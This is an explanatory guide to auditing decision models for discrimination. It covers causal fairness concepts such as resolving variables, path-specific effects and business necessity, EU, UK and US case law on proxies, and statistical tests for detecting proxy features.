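An auditor can make the rule less strict by accepting some descendants as legitimate grounds for a decision. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call these resolving variables, meaning variables that the protected feature influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision shows unresolved discrimination if at least one path of arrows runs from the protected feature to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. Other researchers use different names for the same idea, such as "admissible attributes" in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020).

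In the employer's formula, the result depends on what the auditor accepts:

| Accepted as resolving | Effect of being a woman that remains |
|---|---|
| nothing | −25 points |
| the degree | −15 points |
| experience | −10 points |
| the degree and experience | 0 points |

The model and the applicants are the same in every row. An auditor who accepts the degree but not experience would fail the model for a 15-point gap, while one who accepts both would find nothing wrong.

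Accepting a variable also permits any influence that passes through it to other features. Suppose the test includes programming questions, so that a technical degree adds 20 points to the test score. Sex then lowers women's average score by 4 points through the degree, which makes the test a descendant of sex. Under the strict rule, the employer could use no features. If the auditor accepts the degree as a resolving variable, the employer can use the test again, because sex affects the test only through the degree.

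Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish a sceptic, who suspects every path from the protected feature until someone justifies it, from a benevolent auditor, who allows every path unless it runs through a variable that someone has marked as unacceptable. They call such a variable a proxy, but only if it is a descendant of the protected feature.

The starting point matters most when nobody has yet examined the variables. A sceptic would then fail the employer over the full 25 points, and a benevolent auditor would pass it. The sceptical approach suits an audit better, because the employer knows why it rewards experience and can explain it, while applicants usually don't know the formula.

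### Was choice of department a good reason?

The best-known disputed resolving variable is choice of department in the Berkeley admissions of 1973, which the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues studied in 1975. Across the six largest departments together, the gap between men and women was wider than the nine points for the whole university:

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
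|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 44.5% | 30.4% |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments and at a slightly lower rate in the other two. But half of the men applied to departments A and B, which accepted most of their applicants, compared with only 7% of the women. If the men had spread their applications across the six departments as the women did, about 30% of them would have been admitted, the same as the women. So the 14-point gap disappears if choice of department is a resolving variable and remains in full if it isn't.

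Kusner and colleagues suggest that one might accept it by judging that applicants' free choice of department outweighs any cultural background that shaped the choice. Plečko and Bareinboim's version of the example instead attributes the difference in choices to "various societal pressures". Bickel and his colleagues had similarly concluded in 1975 that upbringing and schooling steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

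Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. If the complaint is that admissions committees turned women away for being women, applicants' choice of department is a good answer, since a committee can only choose among the people who apply to it. It is a weaker answer if the complaint is against the university, which decides how many places each department gets. If women avoided department A because its professors treated female students badly, accepting that answer would excuse the university's own discrimination. The admissions figures don't show whether this happened.

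More detailed data can rule out some explanations. Plečko and Bareinboim describe two imaginary universities with the same 14-point gap between men's and women's admission rates. One admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of arts applicants, regardless of sex, but 70% of men and only 50% of women apply to the sciences. The other ignores departments and admits 24% of men and 10% of women. A table of admissions by department and sex would distinguish the two.

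But Kilbertus and colleagues prove that such data are not always enough. They construct two causal graphs that have the same resolving variable and produce exactly the same data. In one graph, the protected feature influences the best possible prediction only through the resolving variable, while in the other it also influences the prediction by another path. So even an auditor who has decided which variables to accept may need to know how the data were generated.

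### Judging paths instead of variables

Sometimes a variable is partly acceptable. Suppose one of the 1.5 years that women lose comes from parental leave, and the other half-year comes from earlier employers who refused to hire them. Suppose also that interviewers give lower marks for commitment to applicants who have taken parental leave, and that the employer adds those marks to the score. Sex now influences the score along three paths, apart from the degree:

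- sex → parental leave → experience → score
- sex → refusals by earlier employers → experience → score
- sex → parental leave → commitment mark → score

An auditor might accept that people on leave gain less experience, but object to the employer passing on earlier discrimination or treating mothers as uncommitted. The auditor cannot express this view through any choice of resolving variables. Accepting experience would also excuse the earlier discrimination, and accepting parental leave would also excuse treating mothers as uncommitted.

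The auditor can instead judge each path separately by measuring its path-specific effect, the part of the total effect that travels along that path. For example, the path through refusals has an effect of −5 points (10 × −0.5). Kusner and colleagues give a version of counterfactual fairness for this purpose. The auditor lists the unfair paths, holds features that are not on them at their actual values, and requires that changing the protected feature make no difference along the unfair paths.

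Kilbertus and colleagues consider judging individual paths tedious and think judging variables covers most cases. With ten features between sex and the decision, each of which can influence all the later ones, there are 1,024 paths. The employer's file also probably records years of experience but not the reasons for the missing years. Judging paths is therefore worth the effort mainly when a single feature makes a large difference to the result and people disagree about how the difference arose.

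### Business necessity

Plečko and Bareinboim connect these choices to the legal idea of business necessity, which lets an organisation use a feature that disadvantages a protected group if the business really needs it. They sort the features into two groups. Mediators are features that the protected one may influence, and confounders are features that are correlated with it for other reasons. The auditor then decides which group, if either, belongs in the business-necessity set. The test has three parts:

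1. Measure the direct effect of the protected feature. Business necessity never excuses this part, which Plečko and Bareinboim treat as evidence of disparate treatment.
2. Measure the indirect effect through the mediators, unless they are in the set.
3. Measure the spurious effect, which comes from the confounders, unless they are in the set.

The third part covers the cases that the rule about descendants misses. In the religion example, first language is a confounder. A gap between religious groups that arises through language counts as evidence of disparate impact unless the auditor accepts first language as a business necessity.

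Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the test with 2018 US census data on government employees, among whom men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They estimated a direct effect of about $10,000 and an indirect effect of about $5,100 through family status, education and type of work. The analyst in their example put the confounders (age, race and nationality) in the business-necessity set, left the mediators out, and found evidence of discrimination in both the direct and indirect effects. But the direct effect includes every influence of sex that the data don't record, such as differences in how people negotiate their pay, so it isn't proof that managers paid women less for being women.

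Treating all the mediators as one group is crude, because few people would consider family status and education equally good reasons for higher pay. As Regoli and colleagues note, Plečko and Bareinboim extended the method in 2024 so that an auditor can accept some mediators or confounders and not others.

The contents of the set also determine which kind of equality the model can achieve. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) describes an experiment that removed the influence of everything outside the set from the data and then trained a predictor. With an empty set, the gap between the groups' predictions was smallest, but the predictor was furthest from predictive parity, under which people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group. The same conflict arose over COMPAS. An auditor who decides what counts as a business necessity therefore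 also decides how to trade one kind of equality for the other.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) adds a distinction for models that turn a score into a yes-or-no decision. A path that meets weak business necessity is allowed to carry a difference between groups into the score, but the cut-off must not increase that difference. Under strong business necessity, the cut-off is allowed to increase it too. In the earlier lending example, a cut-off turned a ten-point difference in repayment into a hundred-point difference in loans. A lender might have a good reason to let the ten points affect the score but no good reason to let the cut-off add the other ninety.

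### Who may declare a variable resolving

Cooper and Bousdira leave the choice of resolving variables to the law and to experts in the field. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) leaves it to "modelers and stakeholder" and describes it as a deliberate judgement about what is fair in the particular situation. Neither approach settles whose judgement prevails when the people choosing disagree. The employer has an obvious interest in accepting both experience and the degree as resolving variables, since the model then passes with an effect of zero.

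Courts have mostly dealt with this problem by deciding who has to prove what. In *Griggs* (1971), the US Supreme Court rejected a company's high-school diploma requirement, which excluded far more Black than white applicants, because the company hadn't shown that the diploma had anything to do with the jobs. An employer that rewards technical degrees would need a similar justification. This may be easy to provide for a programming job, but a general preference for technical people would not be enough.

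Courts have been more willing to accept experience. In *Cadman* (2006), a woman complained that her employer's pay scale rewarded length of service, which tended to favour men. The EU's Court of Justice held that employers don't normally have to justify such a scale for each job, because experience generally helps people work better. They must do so only if the worker produces evidence that raises serious doubts about this. The case was about pay, but an auditor could sensibly treat experience in hiring the same way, accepting it at first and looking more closely if there is reason to doubt that it matters for the job.

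The evidence should also justify the way the model uses the feature. Experience may matter for a job without every year being worth 10 points. Suppose the employer's records show that people improve for about five years and then level off. The employer could stop awarding points after the fifth year. If men and women differ by only 0.4 years in the experience that still counts, the effect shrinks from −15 points to −4, and the score remains just as useful to the employer. An auditor should be reluctant to accept the original version of a feature when an equally useful version with a smaller effect is available.

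A second ground is the cause of the difference. If an employer is hiring from its own staff, and women have less experience because the employer gave them fewer assignments, it can't use experience to justify the gap. A new employer that had no part in causing the difference may acceptably use experience as a reason, although applicants might still object that this passes on someone else's discrimination.

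The employer can propose resolving variables and supply the evidence, but someone without a stake in the result should decide which ones to accept. The auditor should write down the decision before seeing how much of the gap each variable explains, and publish the result with and without each disputed variable. Readers who reject experience as a reason can then see the 15 points.

### Can causal fairness leave everyone worse off?

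In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences* (2022), Hamed Nilforoshan, Johann Gaebler, Ravi Shroff and Sharad Goel studied several causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. They proved that policies satisfying these definitions are almost always Pareto dominated, meaning that there is another policy that everyone with a stake in the decisions would prefer.

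Under some conditions, a lottery is the only admissions policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness. Suppose the auditor knows only the odds of each record an applicant might have had in another group. Counterfactual fairness then requires the applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance across those possible records. If an applicant has the highest chance of anyone, all their counterfactual versions must have that same chance, or the average would be lower. If an applicant with any record in one group could have had any record in the other, the same reasoning applies to everyone, and the college has to admit all applicants with equal probability.

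A hypothetical college with 100 places shows the drawback of admitting students by lottery. It has 100 applicants from a majority group, 60 of them well prepared, and 100 from a minority group, 40 of them well prepared. A lottery admits, on average, 50 people from each group, including 30 well-prepared majority students and 20 well-prepared minority students. The college could instead admit 49 well-prepared majority students, all 40 well-prepared minority students and 11 other minority students. This policy would admit more well-prepared students from each group, 89 in total instead of 50, and one more minority student. People who care about preparation and people who care about diversity would both prefer it.

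An auditor can check the theorem's assumptions. Stakeholders may disagree about how much diversity matters, but they must agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants would be worth admitting if there were room for everyone. "Almost always" means that exceptions are mathematically rare among all possible populations, but the loss in any particular population may still be small.

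The lottery also depends on uncertainty about what people would have been like in another group. Fair Add avoids that uncertainty by assuming that each law student would have kept the same distance from the average in any group, so a school that used it could still rank applicants by that distance. A policy can always use features that the protected one doesn't influence along an unfair path. The employer in the scoring example could still rank people by the test, and could also use the degree if it were accepted as a resolving variable.

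Another reply, from Kusner and colleagues, is that the outcome a model predicts may itself be a product of discrimination, as when someone defaults on a loan because an employer's prejudice left them without a job. If so, a policy that gets the best results on that outcome isn't necessarily better. This reply is reasonable for first-year grades or arrest records but much weaker in medicine. If past discrimination has made members of one group more likely to have a disease, a screening programme that ignores the difference will miss more of their cases.

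The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to building a model around a causal definition than to using such a definition in an audit. An auditor who finds that sex lowers women's scores by 15 points through its effect on experience can ask the employer to justify or reduce the difference, without requiring it to be exactly zero.

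## When the law treats a proxy as the protected feature

An employer that rewards experience can defend the practice by showing that experience matters for the job. This defence works only if the practice counts as indirect discrimination. If a court decides that using a feature amounts to using sex, the practice counts as direct discrimination, which a decision-maker in the EU or the UK can rarely justify.

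Organisations cannot justify using a protected feature, or a proxy the law treats as one, by showing that it predicts accurately. Women make fewer car insurance claims on average, but in *Test-Achats* (2011) the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers may not use sex to set premiums. There are a few exceptions, such as the UK's Equality Act, which lets organisations justify direct discrimination by age and therefore the use of a proxy that the law treats as age.

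A feature that isn't on the legal list of protected features may get the same strict treatment as one that is. The auditor then can't accept it as a resolving variable, however good the organisation's reason for using it.

### Capacity and use

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares the meanings researchers have given to "proxy" and breaks them into parts. The two parts that matter most to an auditor are proxy capacity, which is how well someone could recover the protected feature from the proxy, and proxy use, which is how far the proxy changes the model's output.

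A feature can have the capacity to reveal a protected feature even if the model doesn't use that information. A photograph usually reveals skin colour, but a model that checks whether people are wearing glasses may not use it. In the segregated town, postcode had both capacity and use, because it was a good guide to race and it determined the outcome of every application.

Capacity alone is a poor test because nearly every feature has some. Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label features as proxies when they have little to do with the protected one. Capacity varies with the population, so a feature might be unrelated to race across Georgia but closely related to it in Atlanta. It also depends on the other features. The language someone speaks at home reveals much more about whether they are an immigrant once you know which country the home is in.

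Weerts and colleagues use capacity and use to define a test for direct discrimination under EU law. Under their test, a model discriminates directly if it contains a feature, or a combination of features, that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, and applying it leaves someone worse off. An inextricable link is much closer than an ordinary correlation.

They present this as the clearest basis for a legal claim. A model that passes the test may still discriminate directly, for example if a manager chose its inputs to exclude a group.

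### Pregnancy, pensions and headscarves

The best-known inextricable link is between pregnancy and sex. In June 1981 Ms Dekker, who was pregnant, applied to be an instructor at a Dutch youth training centre. Inclusive Employers recounts that the centre thought she was the best candidate but rejected her because it couldn't afford both her maternity leave and a replacement.

In 1990 the Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination. According to the case summary *Case C-177/88 Dekker*, the court reasoned that only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy, and that the financial loss did not justify the refusal. Everyone the centre's rule could harm was a woman, even though pregnancy is a poor way to sort all applicants by sex, since most women aren't pregnant at any given time.

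The leading UK case is *James v Eastleigh* (1990). A council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James had to pay while his wife did not, though both were 61. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, found direct sex discrimination.

UK courts now look for what they call exact correspondence, which means that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, even if some people with that characteristic are unaffected. The people aged 60 to 64 who had to pay were all men, and it didn't matter that men of 70 could swim for free.

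By this standard, postcode is not the same as race in the segregated town, because the lender refused 10 white applicants from the south as well as 80 Black ones. Unless the lender chose postcode because of race, a claim would have to be for indirect discrimination, and the lender could try to justify the rule.

The Court of Justice took a looser approach in *WABE* (2021), which concerned two German employers whose dress rules affected Muslim women who wore headscarves. One ran nurseries and banned all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief. The court did not consider this direct discrimination, since anyone may have a religion or belief. The other, a chain of chemists, banned only large and conspicuous signs. The court held that this could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering.

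Weerts and colleagues point out that the second ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge, so the correspondence isn't exact. UK courts can take EU judgments from after 2020 into account but don't have to follow them, so a UK auditor may have a narrower test to apply than a French one.

### Where people were born and where they live

In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender handling a car loan asked Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen, for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia. It did not ask his partner, who was born in Denmark. The Court of Justice found no discrimination based on ethnic origin. It held that ethnic origin depends on many factors and that country of birth alone does not place anyone in an ethnic group.

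Treating a neighbourhood differently can be direct discrimination if the decision-maker does so because of its residents' ethnicity. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, and at less than two metres elsewhere. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most of the residents, even though the shopkeeper who complained was not Roma.

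The court returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Slagelse*, a case about Danish public housing. Danish law required some estates to reduce their share of public family housing, which meant ending some tenancies. These estates had social problems such as unemployment and crime, and for five years more than half of their residents had been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Estates with similar problems but fewer such residents did not face the same requirement. Eurojus' *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* notes that most of the tenants affected were Danish citizens.

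*Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, repeats that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough by itself to establish ethnic origin, but a court may consider either together with other factors, such as language and religion. A category that covers many ethnic origins can still be inseparably linked to ethnic origin, and the documents behind a law can help show this. The Court of Justice left the final decision to the Danish court.

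Atrey (2026), in *Addressing Xenophobia in EU Law*, reads the judgment as bringing proxies squarely within direct discrimination, because the court looks for the real reason behind a distinction instead of relying on its wording, and adds that this blurs the line with indirect discrimination. Eurojus welcomes the ruling as a departure from *Jyske Finans*, but this slightly overstates the change because the court kept the earlier case's main point about country of birth.

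In a credit model, a plain column for country of birth probably doesn't count as ethnic origin. A column that sorts applicants into "Western" and "non-Western" is much riskier, especially if the developers' notes show they were thinking about ethnicity. The auditor should read those notes as well as the list of inputs.

### The "but for" question

In difficult cases, courts often ask whether the person would have been treated better but for the protected characteristic. Mr James would have reached pension age if he had been a woman, and Ms Dekker would not have been pregnant if she had been a man.

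Weerts and colleagues conclude from such cases that direct discrimination requires a deterministic link between the proxy and the protected feature, one that follows from a law, biology or the rules of a religion, while a statistical link is enough for indirect discrimination. No court has stated their interpretation as a rule, but it fits most of the cases.

The law doesn't treat a feature as protected just because it is a descendant of a protected feature. In the earlier hiring example, sex influences experience through career gaps, but many women have no gaps and some men do, so a court would probably treat a rule that rewards experience as indirect rather than direct discrimination. Maternity leave is different because only women take it.

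The "but for" question can also lead to the wrong answer. In the UK case *B v A*, a woman was dismissed after her relationship with her manager broke down. She argued that she would have kept her job but for being a woman. The tribunal rejected the claim because the reason for the dismissal was the end of the relationship, and her sex was only part of the background.

A proxy must therefore have a significant influence on the result, although it need not be the main reason. A column for maternity leave doesn't make a model's decisions discriminatory if it has no effect on them. An auditor can test for an effect by changing the entry and running the model again, which isn't possible when a manager makes the decision.

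### Two harmless features that identify men

Sometimes no single feature is closely linked to sex, but two together are. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that used to admit only boys. Suppose it takes pupils aged 11 to 18 and first admitted girls in 1990. Many of its former pupils are women, so having gone there doesn't show that someone is a man, and neither does being over 55. But in 2026, every former pupil over 55 is a man.

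If a model subtracts points for this combination, everyone it penalises is a man, and the correspondence is exact. If it adds points, everyone who gains is a man, but most men miss out along with all women. That fits the UK wording less neatly, although Weerts and colleagues would still call a requirement that only these men can meet inherently discriminatory.

EU case law gives some support for treating a proxy as the protected feature. In *Maruko* (2008), a German pension fund refused a survivor's pension to a man whose registered partner had died. The fund paid only spouses, and same-sex couples couldn't marry. Unmarried straight partners would also have received nothing, but the Court of Justice held that the refusal could be direct discrimination based on sexual orientation.

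Courts have not settled how complicated a combination of features they will accept as a proxy for sex. Two features are easy to explain to a judge, but a model might need 40 features to identify the same men. An auditor who finds such a large combination should report it without assuming that a court would treat it as sex.

### Proxies that predict because of the protected trait

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) proposes a definition for US law that, unlike the European test, centres on prediction. It treats proxy discrimination as a form of disparate impact in which a neutral-looking feature is useful to an organisation at least partly because of its link with the protected trait. This can happen unintentionally when the trait itself helps to predict what the organisation wants to know.

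Huntington's disease is a clear example. A variant of one gene almost always causes it, and people without the variant never develop it. If the law forbids an insurer to use genetic tests, its model may use visits to a support group's website as a proxy instead.

Suppose 40 of every 100 visitors and almost none of the other applicants carry the variant. A carrier costs the insurer 100 a year on average, and anyone else costs 10. Visitors then cost an average of 46 and other applicants about 10, so a visit is a useful predictor. If the insurer knew who carried the variant, the visit would not improve its predictions, because it is useful only as a substitute for the genetic test.

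Another of their examples fits the definition for one trait but not another. A life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that wants African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. But it is probably not a proxy for race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black, because membership would predict claims just as well among people of the same race.

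This definition and the European test can give opposite answers. Pregnancy predicts the cost of maternity leave even among women, so by Prince and Schwarcz's definition it isn't a proxy for sex, yet Ms Dekker won her case. If part-time work predicted fewer car accidents only because more women than men work part-time and women drive more carefully, it would be a proxy for sex by their definition. But men work part-time too, so a European court would probably treat its use as indirect rather than direct discrimination.

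In the EU and the UK, an auditor should follow the courts on which features to treat as protected. Prince and Schwarcz's definition is more useful for deciding whether an organisation has a good reason to use the other features. If a feature predicts only because it reveals sex, the organisation has little independent reason to use it.

Suppose a job requires tall people, and a model without data on height favours applicants whose viewing habits suggest that they are men. One remedy is to add height to the data, so that clues about sex no longer improve the model's predictions. The employer would still have to justify the height requirement, which excludes more women than men.

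### Intent and proxy caps in the United States

Purpose matters more in US law than it did in Eastleigh, where the council lost without having a discriminatory purpose. A US claim of disparate treatment generally requires an intent to discriminate or a rule that openly classifies people by a protected trait. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs, although at least 98% of the veterans were men. The woman who sued had to show that the state passed the law because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it.

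A very close link between a proxy and a protected feature can still be evidence of intent. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a university that rejects applicants with an accent, in a population where accent substitutes for national origin 95% of the time. The closer the link, the harder it is to believe the university didn't notice it, and the case against the university is even stronger if someone has pointed it out. An audit report can point out the link, so an American organisation that receives such a report should not leave a near-perfect proxy in place without a good reason.

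How the proxy got into the model also matters. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) links deliberately written rules to disparate treatment and patterns learned from old data to disparate impact. The federal retreat from disparate impact therefore weakens protection against learned proxies the most.

Fagan proposes to regulate a model's proxy power, which combines how strongly its features correlate with a protected trait and how much they contribute to the prediction. If two models are equally accurate, the firm should use the one with less proxy power. Since small differences are hard to measure, Fagan suggests that regulators could eventually cap proxy power, and uses 5% as an illustration.

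One of Fagan's ways to measure proxy power is to add race to the model and see how much more of the variation in repayment the model explains. If the share explained rises from 65% to 70%, race adds five percentage points, and a lender under a 5% cap could stop looking for a better model.

This measure can miss the worst proxies. In another of Fagan's examples, a bank predicts defaults perfectly from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they have. These features work only because they reveal marital status, a protected ground. But adding marital status can't improve a perfect prediction, so the increase is zero and the model would meet any cap. Fagan does warn that the measure needs careful analysis. A regulator setting a cap would also need to account for how well the existing features reveal the protected trait.

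### Laws that name proxies

Lawmakers can settle whether a proxy counts as the protected feature by naming it in the law. In *Gilbert* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that an employer's disability plan could exclude pregnancy without discriminating by sex. Congress responded in 1978 by writing pregnancy into the definition of sex discrimination at work.

The law changed in a similar way for hairstyles. In *Rogers* (1981), a federal court let American Airlines ban cornrows, even though the employee who sued had linked the style to Black American culture. In 2019 California extended its legal definition of race to include hair texture and styles such as braids and locks, and other states have passed similar laws.

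Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using zip codes (US postcodes) as a proxy for a protected class when they use AI in hiring and other employment decisions. The words "as a proxy" leave some doubt about whether an employer could still use a zip code to estimate an applicant's commute. If travel time matters for the job, the auditor can avoid the problem by asking the employer to use it instead of the zip code, and then comparing the results by race.

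California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy more broadly, as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. They don't specify how close the correlation must be. An employer who uses a proxy breaks the rules only if that use discriminates. An auditor in California should therefore look for correlated features but can't fail a model merely for containing one.

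The UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission has recently looked at proxies in job advertising. *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, an event notice from the ODI, a British non-profit that promotes trust in data, describes the regulator's work with LinkedIn on tools that let employers choose who sees an advert. Targeting by current employer, education or group membership can steer women towards care work and men towards better-paid technical jobs.

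The notice describes this as a risk of indirect discrimination and mentions recommendations for advertising platforms. It does not mention formal guidance on when a proxy counts as the characteristic itself, so UK auditors still have to rely on the court cases.

### Sorting the proxies

For each likely proxy, the auditor can ask whether a law, a biological fact, a definition or a religious duty ties the feature to a protected characteristic, and whether everyone who loses because of the feature has that characteristic. If both answers are yes, the auditor adds the feature to the protected set. The model must not depend on it, and the auditor should not accept a business reason for using it unless the law makes an exception.

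If the answer to either question is no, the auditor normally leaves the feature out of the protected set, compares results across the protected groups, and asks the organisation to justify any gap the feature causes. In the EU, *WABE* and *Maruko* make the second question slightly too strict, so a feature with a clear legal or religious link to a protected group may belong in the protected set even if it also disadvantages a few people outside that group.

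| Feature | Treatment in an EU or UK audit |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy or maternity leave | Protect |
| "Husband" or "wife" in a field for family role | Protect as sex |
| Pension status, if pension age differs by sex | Protect as sex |
| Former pupil of the boys' school and over 55 | Protect the combination as sex if it lowers the score; otherwise get legal advice |
| Large religious head covering in a video interview | Protect as religion in the EU; get legal advice in the UK |
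| "Western" or "non-Western" origin | Protect as ethnic origin in the EU until a lawyer advises otherwise; get legal advice in the UK |
| Country of birth | Examine for justification |
| Postcode, first language or part-time work | Examine for justification |

The auditor still needs to examine the second group carefully. If part-time work stops predicting accidents once the auditor takes sex into account, the insurer should drop it or find a direct measure of careful driving, such as how often a driver brakes suddenly. If it still predicts accidents among drivers of the same sex, perhaps because part-time workers drive less, the insurer has a better case for using it, though recording mileage might work just as well.

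In a US audit, the features to protect outright are those named in the applicable statute, such as pregnancy in employment, and any proxy the organisation chose because of its link to a protected trait. If the organisation chose a near-perfect proxy for another reason but keeps it after learning of the link, the auditor should ask for a written reason for keeping it and refer the feature to a lawyer.

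## Testing which features the model relies on

An auditor who lists likely proxies from memory will think of postcode and part-time work but may miss an unexpected feature. Tests on the data and the model can find such a feature, and can also show that a suspected proxy makes no difference. Some tests measure proxy capacity (how well a feature reveals a protected one), and others measure proxy use (how much the feature changes the model's output).

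### How an average hides a near-perfect proxy

Weerts and colleagues measured the capacity of features to act as proxies in the Adult dataset, the census records of 48,842 Americans. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one feature reduces the uncertainty about another. On their scale, 0 means two features are unrelated and 1 means each determines the other. The most likely proxy for sex was a person's relationship to the householder, at 0.271. For race it was native country, at only 0.094. An auditor who looked only for values near 1 would have flagged neither.

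The counts behind the 0.271 are much more alarming:

| Relationship to householder | Men | Women | Share who are men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 19,715 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| Wife | 3 | 2,328 | 0.1% |
| Not in family | 6,713 | 5,870 | 53% |
| Own child | 4,205 | 3,376 | 55% |
| Unmarried | 1,197 | 3,928 | 23% |
| Other relative | 817 | 689 | 54% |

"Husband" and "Wife" cover 45% of the people in the data and identify their sex almost perfectly. But mutual information averages over everyone, and most of the other people fall into categories that reveal little about sex, so the result looks modest. A model could still give extra points for "Husband", and almost everyone who benefited would be a man.

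Correlation can miss even more of the link between a feature and a group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, simulated a numeric feature and a group that made up 20% of the population. In one narrow band near the middle of the feature's range, more than 90% of people belonged to the group. The correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02, because members had nearly the same average value as everyone else. Most machine-learning models can treat one band differently from its neighbours, so they could easily single these people out.

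### A threshold that adjusts to the size of the group

Sharma's remedy is to examine each value of a feature separately and flag the feature if even one value is concentrated enough in a protected group. For a numeric feature, the auditor examines ranges of values, each containing, for example, a tenth of the data.

The auditor then has to decide how concentrated is too concentrated. A fixed cut-off, such as 95% group members, seems natural but treats groups unevenly. The reason lies in Bayes' rule, which works with odds, meaning the chance of something divided by the chance of its opposite:

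odds of membership among people with the value = B × odds of membership in the whole population

Here B is the strength of the evidence that the value provides. It equals the share of group members who have the value divided by the share of non-members who do. If 38% of women and 2% of men have a certain job title, then B is 19 for women.

A 95% cut-off means odds of 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. If the group is half the population, its odds start at 1, so a value needs a B of 19 to reach the cut-off. If the group is 3% of the population, its odds start at 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.031, so the value needs a B of about 614. A fixed cut-off would therefore miss most proxies for small minorities.

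Sharma fixes B instead and lets the cut-off vary. If π is the group's share of the population, the test flags a feature when the share of group members at some value reaches

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

| Group's share of the population | B needed to reach a fixed 95% | Cut-off T if B is fixed at 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

Sharma ran the test on the Adult data with B = 19. It flagged "Husband" for men and "Wife" for women, as well as work in private households, where 94% of the 242 workers were women. It also flagged several countries of origin for Asian and Pacific Islander people, who were 3% of the sample. One was Japan, although only 58% of the 92 people from Japan belonged to that group. A fixed 95% cut-off would have missed Japan and India.

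Mutual information ranked the countries badly. For this group, it scored "United States" above the Philippines, China, India and Vietnam, although only 1% of the people from the United States belonged to the group. "United States" scored high because it covers 90% of the sample, so it slightly improves predictions of group membership for many people.

The adjustable threshold can flag weak proxies when a group is very small. For people of "other" race, who were under 1% of the sample, the cut-off was about 14%, and the test flagged the Dominican Republic because 20% of the people from there were in the group. A rule against people from the Dominican Republic would mostly affect the 80% who were not. No court that looks for an exact correspondence would treat that country as the protected feature. An auditor can use a flag to decide where to look, but still has to read the actual percentages.

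The auditor also needs safeguards against chance, because the test picks the most extreme value of each feature. Sharma leaves out values with fewer than 30 records and compares T with the lower end of a confidence interval. The 30-record minimum excludes Laos, for example, even though all 23 people from Laos in the data were Asian or Pacific Islander.

The choice of B matters more than any of these details. In Californian census data, Sharma tested education as a proxy for "some other race", a group that makes up 11.7% of the population. Among people without a high-school diploma, the group's share was at least 29%. Education therefore counts as a proxy at B = 3, a conventional minimum for evidence worth reporting, where the cut-off is 28%, but not at B = 19, where the cut-off is 72%.

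Sharma thinks B should reflect the organisation's position, and suggests using features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, as reference points. A lender could abuse this freedom by setting B just high enough to clear its own features. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace, paid for the research and has patents pending on the method. These concerns don't make the formula wrong, but the auditor should choose B instead of the lender, and should do so before seeing the results.

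Sharma's paper also proposes altering a flagged feature instead of deleting it. A second model uses the applicant's other features to learn a correction that blurs the revealing values. In the education example, the altered feature no longer reached the cut-off and kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost, depending on the strength of the correction. This is promising for a feature with a real business use, but much less suitable for "Husband", which the auditor has already decided to protect.

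### Does the feature predict anything else?

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has used a different definition of a proxy. In *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) asked whether a feature predicts repayment within each demographic group or only works as "a surrogate for group membership". As in Prince and Schwarcz's definition, a feature is a proxy if it predicts nothing among people in the same group. They built a credit-scoring model and re-estimated it within single groups. They found little or no sign of proxies for race or sex, but the average age of a person's credit accounts was partly a proxy for the person's own age.

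Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*, an undated company web page, describes a similar check. It gives the example of first names, which may predict repayment only because they reveal age. James and Mary were the most common names for babies in the 1950s, and Michael and Jessica in the 1990s.

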